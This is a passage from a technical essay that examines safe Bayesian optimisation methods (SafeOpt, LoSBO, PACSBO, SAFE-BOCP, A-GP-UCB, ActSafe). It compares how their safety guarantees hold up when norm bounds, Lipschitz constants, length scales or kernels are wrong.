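Larger noise would hurt LoSBO more than SafeOpt. SafeOpt's GP averages repeated measurements, while LoSBO certifies from single readings, so repeats help only if one of them comes out high. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit. If an engineer sets the noise bound E to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 2.7%, so the guarantee is again only probabilistic.

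LoSBO also has no proof that it finds a good setting. In SafeOpt, narrowing the interval at a setting eventually certifies its neighbours, and the 2015 proof depends on this. In LoSBO, the GP can become confident about a setting while the readings there remain too low to certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore in some pathological cases, though they saw none in their experiments. They argue that a user can change β if the search goes poorly, which would be dangerous in SafeOpt. Giving up the proof of finding a good setting is reasonable for a user whose main concern is avoiding accidents.

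Both algorithms need a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid and keeps the safety guarantee. Under LoSBO's rule, the safe set is a union of balls around the tried settings, so the variant uses standard local optimisation to search each ball separately for the highest μ + βσ. On one-dimensional functions, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than SafeOpt with the proven β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on benchmark functions with up to ten inputs.

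### Whether L is easier to know than B

Tokmak and colleagues object that users do not know L or the noise limit either, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that L cannot be estimated from data in a safety-critical task, because the trials needed would themselves have to be safe. They defend L because engineers understand it and control engineers have used such limits for decades. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* names two possible sources for L, physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case.

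Assuming a Lipschitz constant L is mathematically weaker than assuming a norm bound. A norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant in the kernel's distance, but the converse can fail. For example, the function |x| never changes faster than at rate 1, but its norm is infinite under the two smoother Matérn kernels mentioned above.

However, the system that turns unstable at a = 1 is as much a problem for L as for B. An L large enough to cover the sudden drop in performance may shrink the certified radius to almost nothing, and a smaller L invalidates the guarantee.

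Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig dropped the Lipschitz constant L from the practical variant of SafeOpt-MC and relied on the kernel, which they considered more intuitive. Fiedler and colleagues leave such variants out of their study, arguing that an algorithm should use a Lipschitz constant if the user has one. The two groups disagree about what engineers know, and on this Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument. An engineer can compare a slope with a simulation or a physical model, while even experts cannot say what a norm of 10 would mean for a particular drone. But this shows only that L is easier to discuss, and a user can still get it wrong.

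### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep B but try to learn it during the search. They start from the norm of the GP's mean function, which tends to approach the true norm from below as samples accumulate. A neural network trained on artificial functions uses this norm to produce a first estimate of B. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and checks that the estimate is at least the average of their norms plus a margin.

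Under their theorem, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions' average norm is at least the norm of f. This probability is over the computer's random draws, and the margin only corrects for drawing finitely many functions. The theorem separately assumes that f resembles those functions. They admit that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the samples are few and the range of random coefficients is too narrow. The user chooses that range, which replaces part of the guess about B with a guess about coefficients.

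The estimate improves with data. For a function of norm 1, the required B fell from 5.71 with 5 samples to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. PACSBO also tuned a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a rotating arm, without a failure in 15 samples. The 2024 paper leaves a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to future work.

The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gives that proof under the different assumption that, at every step, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm can then discard some of the largest random norms and use the largest remaining one as B. In their experiments, it generated 1000 functions and could discard nearly 80 under the theory. With their settings, the theorem guarantees a completely safe run with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, and this guarantee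 itself holds with 99% confidence. That is much weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee of 99% when B is correct and δ = 0.01.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions, and it fell below the true norm for only two. But they built these functions much as the algorithm builds its random ones, as sums of kernel copies with random centres and coefficients, so the test favoured the assumption. They acknowledge that f is one fixed function, that nobody can sample from the distribution "nature" drew it from, and that their method therefore imposes a prior and is essentially Bayesian. SafeOpt's theorem was attractive partly because it holds for each fixed function without such a prior.

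Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small cubes around the tried settings. A cube far from the unstable region can have a much smaller norm, which allows faster exploration, and the algorithm can use a finer grid inside each cube. The algorithm stayed safe and improved performance on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, while SafeOpt often violated the threshold with a small B and mostly stalled with a large one. It also completed 30 safe trials on a real Furuta pendulum. A data-driven estimate is clearly better than a B guessed in advance and never revised, although its guarantee depends on an assumption that no user can check.

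Wenzel and colleagues give the estimate a stronger mathematical basis, but for an easier problem. For Matérn and similar kernels, they prove that if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between f and the smallest-norm function through the samples shrinks at a predictable rate as the samples become denser. They compute the norm of this function on increasingly dense grids, fit a curve to the results and take the value at which the curve levels out as their estimate. A second method adds up the estimated remaining increases in the norm to get an upper bound.

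Both methods were very accurate on test functions with known norms. The second is meant to give an upper bound, and Wenzel and colleagues write that it always did, but their results include one exception. For the sine wave under the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873, and the true norm is 4.49880. An error that small would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that the output is an estimate and not a proven bound. They call the algorithms heuristic to some extent, because the theory describes the limit of infinitely many samples and the user has only finitely many.

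The larger obstacle is that the method needs noise-free values on a dense grid, so the user must be able to sample everywhere safely. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6561 in two, while the drone's controller was tuned in about 30 trials. Wenzel and colleagues have in mind functions that a computer can evaluate offline, such as a complicated control law that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. They tried this on the controller of a simulated chemical reactor, and the error bound held at all points of a fine grid. A SafeOpt user could apply the method to a simulator of the machine, but B would then be only as reliable as the simulator.

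New work still assumes that the user knows the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, extend safe optimisation to noise with frequent large errors and noise that varies with the setting. They prove safety and near-optimality, and their formula for β contains the exact norm of every unknown function. The same three researchers had called such knowledge "highly unrealistic" in the PACSBO paper.

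### Limiting the rate of violations

A user who can tolerate a few unsafe trials needs neither B nor L. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents an algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, that lets the user choose the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials. It sets β using online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong. The algorithm keeps a score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher score means a larger β, and once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the seed set remains available.

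In a run of 25 trials with a limit of 10%, the paper's update rate of 2 and a starting score of 0, an unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.92. Each safe trial then lowers it by 0.083, so the algorithm has to stay in the seed set for the next 12 trials before it can explore again.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when safety feedback is noise-free, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run stays within the limit for any constraint function. When the feedback has Gaussian noise of known variance, they prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured safety value clears the threshold by a margin, which is about 2.6 noise standard deviations for 25 trials and δ = 0.1.

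The result is stated for any limit above zero, but it cannot hold for very small limits in a short run. In a run of 25 trials, one unsafe trial is already 4%, and the first trial outside the seed set may be unsafe. The proof also covers only the complete run, so all the permitted violations could come early.

In simulations with noise-free feedback and a 10% limit, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit even with a wrong kernel. With the correct kernel it reached 84.5% of the best possible value, against about 85% for SafeOpt with a valid B. SafeOpt had unsafe trials when B was too small or the kernel was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested film recommendations, counting a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SafeOpt with B = 3 recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within the chosen limit.

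A bad film recommendation does little harm, so a limit on the rate of unsafe trials works well there. It may also work for a robot that can fall over without damage. For such robots, Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that accept a few crashes in exchange for bolder exploration. But if the first crash destroys a drone or injures a patient, there are no later safe trials to bring the average down.

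## Krause's own work on wrong models

Krause has also studied what happens when the assumptions behind these guarantees fail. In one paper, he and his coauthors assume the user knows neither the length scale nor the norm bound. In another, the true function need not belong to the kernel's function space. Both papers are about optimisation without a safety threshold, and they measure success by regret, the total value lost by not choosing the best setting in every trial.

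### Adapting the length scale and the norm bound

Users commonly fit the length scale to the measurements as they arrive. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, explain why this can fail however good the fitting method is. Functions drawn from a GP with a typical kernel vary at much the same rate everywhere, so under the GP model a few samples from a smooth region are strong evidence that the whole function is smooth. But a function in the RKHS can be almost straight except for one narrow bump. If the samples miss the bump, the fitted length scale is too long and the confidence intervals are too narrow to contain the function. In their example, the bump is the global maximum, and the search settles on a lower peak. Samples could miss a narrow dip below a safety threshold in the same way.

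Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, starts from a guessed length scale θ₀ and norm bound B₀ and loosens both over time:

θ_t = θ₀ / g(t), B_t = b(t) g(t)ᵈ B₀

Here d is the number of parameters to tune, and g and b start at 1 and grow without limit. A shorter length scale allows rougher functions, and a larger bound allows more complex ones. The bound has to grow with g because a function's norm can rise when the length scale shrinks. Once the growing class of functions includes f, it continues to include f. The rest of the algorithm works like GP-UCB.

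With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after t trials is at most

2B·t₀ + β√(C t I),

where I is the information in the data under the current length scale and C depends on the noise. The number t₀ marks the trial by which g has reached θ₀/θ and b has reached B/B₀, for the true length scale θ and true bound B. Before t₀ the intervals may miss the function, so the proof simply charges the largest possible loss, 2B, for every trial. After t₀ the usual analysis applies. If g and b grow slowly enough, for example like log t, the average regret per trial tends to zero.

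In their experiments, A-GP-UCB's performance matched the theorem. On functions of norm 4, ordinary GP-UCB with the correct length scale but a norm bound of 0.25 never converged. A-GP-UCB started with the same bound and a length scale ten times too long, and still found nearly optimal settings.

The period before t₀ is the problem for safety. If g(t) = log t and the starting length scale is four times too long, the theorem guarantees nothing about the intervals until trial 55. If the length scale is ten times too long, it guarantees nothing until trial 22,027. Krause's drone had about 30 trials for its first task. The user cannot calculate t₀, because it depends on the unknown θ and B. In the regret bound, a crash during this period is a loss of at most 2B, which can become negligible when averaged over later trials.

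Running the scheme in reverse would not help much. A cautious user could start with a very short length scale and a large norm bound and relax them as data come in, but doing so safely would require evidence that the function is smooth where nobody has sampled. The example with the bump shows why a few samples cannot provide that evidence.

### What a wrong length scale does to the intervals

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argue that choosing too short a length scale is harmless for the squared exponential kernel, because their confidence bound then holds "without change". This is not quite right, because a shorter length scale can increase the function's norm. For example, a function with the value 1 at two settings has a norm of 1.03 if the kernel value between them is 0.9, but 1.35 if a shorter length scale lowers the kernel value to 0.1. By a result that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, dividing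 the length scale by a factor r can multiply the norm by up to r^(d/2), so the user should multiply B by that factor.

In the test by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, the true length scale was 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, so the norm could have been up to 1.58 times larger. They apparently left B unchanged, and the intervals still contained every function in every repetition, presumably because the bound is conservative enough to cover the difference. A length scale that is too short mainly limits exploration, because it widens the intervals away from the data.

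They then swapped the two values, so that the GP's length scale was too long, and drew 10,000 data sets for each of 50 functions. With δ = 0.01, the intervals failed more than the permitted 1% of the time for 6 functions. Requiring more confidence did not solve the problem, as 13 functions exceeded the permitted 0.01% with δ = 0.0001. Reducing δ a hundredfold raised β only from 4.16 to 4.64, which allows for more noise but not for a rougher function.

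None of these failures appeared when they built the test functions from random sums of kernel copies instead of a fixed set of basis functions. Tokmak and colleagues tested their norm estimates on such sums, which is another reason to discount their good results.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself with the proven β, the true norm and a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of runs, while the theorem allows at most 1% when the kernel is correct. The exact figure is doubtful because it is an average over functions, yet they report a lower rate for the worst single function, which is impossible. With a length scale five times too short, the search performed worse still.

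They also gave the GP a squared exponential kernel when the functions came from a rougher Matérn kernel with the same length scale. Performance barely changed, although such functions generally have no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. The mismatch may have mattered little because each rough function was close to a smooth one, a situation Krause studied next.

### Functions that the model does not allow

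In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) assume only that the true function f is close to some function f̃ that the model allows. The norm of f̃ is at most B, and |f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ ε at every setting x. The norm of f itself may be far larger than B, or undefined.

This improves on a plain norm bound. In the earlier example, the ripple is a thousandth as high as the main trend but accounts for nearly all of the norm. If the trend has height 1 and norm 2, and the ripple raises the norm to 20, a user of the standard theory needs B = 20, while the new theory lets them keep B = 2 and count the ripple as a misfit of ε = 0.001.

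The misfit enters the analysis through the measurements. Each reading is f̃(x) plus noise plus a fixed error of at most ε. Repeating a measurement averages out the noise but leaves this error in place. If μ̃ is the prediction that error-free readings of f̃ would have given, and μ is the prediction from the actual readings, Lemma 2 states that after t trials

|μ̃(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (ε√t/√λ) σ(x).

A GP prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, so the errors shift it by their own sum, taken with the same weights. In their proof, Bogunovic and Krause bound this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using the fact that t errors of at most ε form a vector of length at most ε√t.

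If the user knows ε, their algorithm EC-GP-UCB adds the term ε√t/√λ to β and otherwise follows GP-UCB. Its regret after T trials is of the order

B√(γT) + √((ln(1/δ) + γ)γT) + εT√γ.

The first two terms are the usual ones, and their average per trial tends to zero for common kernels. The last term comes from using the wrong model. It grows at least in proportion to T, so the average regret per trial never vanishes. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 5, this term adds about 0.11 per trial, before constants.

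For an unknown ε they propose Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling:

1. All settings start as candidates, and the first episode has one trial.
2. In each trial, the algorithm tries the candidate with the largest σ.
3. At the end of the episode, it computes μ from that episode's readings and drops every candidate whose upper confidence bound is below the best lower bound.
4. It doubles the episode length, returns to the original GP without the old data, and repeats.

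The bounds in step 3 use the ordinary β, as if the model were right. Bogunovic and Krause call them "hallucinated" because they may be invalid, and the algorithm may drop the best setting as a result. They prove that the algorithm always keeps a nearly optimal one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is the same as for EC-GP-UCB, even though the algorithm never receives ε.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order εT in general. The proof uses a function that is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. This function is within ε of one that the model allows. Without noise, an algorithm observes only zeros unless it happens to sample that exact point, so it loses ε in every trial.

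### What this implies for safety

Fiedler and colleagues mention both papers and conclude that neither helps SafeOpt, because the algorithms might sample unsafe settings. Their description of the algorithms is correct. With a typical kernel, σ is the same everywhere before any data arrive, so the first trial of Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling can be anywhere, including at gains that are certain to crash a drone. Later trials go wherever uncertainty is greatest among the remaining candidates, with no seed set to restrict them.

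Low regret does not rule out unsafe trials. If total regret grows like √T, the average per trial tends to zero, but the total can still be 100 after 10,000 trials. That total could come from 100 crashes that each add one unit of regret. Conversely, a perfectly safe search can have high regret indefinitely, because regret is measured against the best setting anywhere, even one the search cannot safely reach.

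Lemma 2 is more useful for safety than the algorithms built on it. Bogunovic and Krause use it to bound regret, but one can combine it with the standard confidence bound for f̃ and the assumption |f − f̃| ≤ ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all settings and after any number of trials,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ε + (β + ε√t/√λ) σ(x).

A SafeOpt user who knows ε and B could therefore certify a setting as safe when μ(x) minus the right-hand side is at least h. The extra width makes EC-GP-UCB more likely to try uncertain settings, but it would make SafeOpt's search more cautious.

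With ε = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and t = 100, the misfit adds 5 to β. At a setting with σ = 0.05, the half-width grows by 5 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30. The ripple with ε = 0.001 would add only 0.1 to β, far less than raising B from 2 to 20 would add.

More data cannot remove the margin. If all t trials are at one setting, σ there is about √(λ/t), so the Lemma 2 term comes to ε and the total margin for misfit approaches 2ε. This is larger than necessary at the tried setting, where the readings measure f directly, but it can be needed at an untried neighbour. Even if the kernel value between the two settings is nearly 1, f may be ε above f̃ at the tried setting and ε below it at the neighbour.

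Elsewhere the formula can be much too cautious, because its √t factor grows with every trial, including those that hardly affect the prediction at x. The proof also gives a tighter bound. If the prediction at x gives the readings weights wᵢ, the errors can shift it by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. A program can compute this bound after each trial, and it is never larger than the one in Lemma 2. Far from all the data, the weights and the shift are nearly zero, while the bound in Lemma 2 is about 5 with the numbers above.

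All of this requires a known ε. If the spike is inverted into a dip, a function can be safe everywhere except at one point, and no measurement elsewhere will reveal the danger. A margin can cover the dip, but the user must know ε to choose its size. Bogunovic and Krause offer a method for unknown ε when the available settings change at random from trial to trial. They run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for ε and discard copies that earn less than their regret bounds imply. In a safety problem, a bad guess could cause accidents before it is discarded, because it is detected through poor results.

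An engineer can discuss ε more easily than B because ε has the same units as the measured quantity. A drone pilot, for example, can interpret a misfit of 5 centimetres in tracking error. But ε only has a value once the user has chosen a kernel and B. The engineer would also have to know that some function of norm B comes within 5 centimetres of the truth everywhere, including the region that a safe search never visits.

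### A rival bound for a wrong kernel

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also prove a confidence bound for a wrong model. Their Theorem 5 assumes that f has norm at most B under an unknown true kernel, whose values differ from those of the user's kernel by at most ε̃. The half-width of the interval becomes

β̃ √(σ²(x) + S²(x)) + C(x)‖**y**‖,

where β̃ is the multiplier with λ + Nε̃ in place of λ, N is the number of samples, and S and C are correction terms that a program can compute. Unlike a regret bound, this result is directly usable for safety.

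When Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe repeated the test with too long a length scale, their new intervals contained every function in every repetition, but at δ = 0.01 the average width was about 96. They call this "some conservatism", which understates the problem. The functions apparently had norm 2, so with k(x, x) = 1 their values could only lie between −2 and 2, and an engineer would learn more from the norm bound alone.

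The test was hard because the two kernels differed by as much as 0.59, but the formula would also give wide intervals for a nearly correct kernel. Part of C is (1/λ + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖)·‖**k**(x)‖, which does not contain ε̃ and so remains even when the two kernels are identical. In Bogunovic and Krause's bound, the extra terms vanish as ε goes to zero. Their lemma is therefore the better starting point for a safe algorithm that tolerates small modelling errors, though neither result helps a user who cannot quantify the error.

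### Later safe-exploration work

In his later work on safety, Krause has mostly looked for better models rather than guarantees that hold when the model is wrong. In 2022 Jonas Rothfuss, Christopher Koenig, Alisa Rupenyan and Krause proposed meta-learning the priors for safe Bayesian optimisation, or learning them from data on related tasks. This could replace a guessed length scale with one based on evidence, but only if the earlier tasks resemble the new one.

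ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, extends safe exploration to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state). It learns a model of the dynamics, which determine the next state from the current state and action. It computes a policy's expected total cost under the worst model that fits the data, and certifies the policy as safe if that cost is within a limit. It also certifies policies close enough to a certified one. It first explores where the model is most uncertain, to enlarge the set of safe policies, and then maximises reward within that set.

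The proof keeps most of SafeOpt's assumptions. The dynamics and the cost must be Lipschitz continuous, the user must supply at least one safe policy, and the noise must be Gaussian. Each component of the dynamics must have norm at most B under a known kernel. From this, As and colleagues derive what they call a well-calibrated model, one whose intervals, with probability at least 1 − δ, contain the true dynamics at every state and action in every round.

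Bounding the norm of the dynamics may be easier than bounding the norm of performance. In Tokmak and colleagues' example, performance changes abruptly when the factor *a* passes 1, but the dynamics only multiply by *a*, so they change smoothly. However, small differences between policies can add up over an episode, and the certification rule allows for this very cautiously. For an episode of 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rule adds about 100 to the cost estimate if a new policy's actions differ from a certified policy's by 0.001 at every step. That is as much as the entire episode can cost.

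ActSafe's guarantee also differs from SafeOpt's in that it limits the expected cost of each policy, not the cost of each episode. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that collides once in ten episodes is acceptable.

As and colleagues state that their results extend to other well-calibrated models. For neural networks, they point to existing recalibration methods. These methods adjust a model until its intervals contain the right share of outcomes on average, which is a much weaker property than having intervals that hold everywhere and in every round. For control from camera images, they use a practical variant with a learned neural model. On standard benchmarks, they report "significantly fewer constraint violations" for this variant, but not zero violations.
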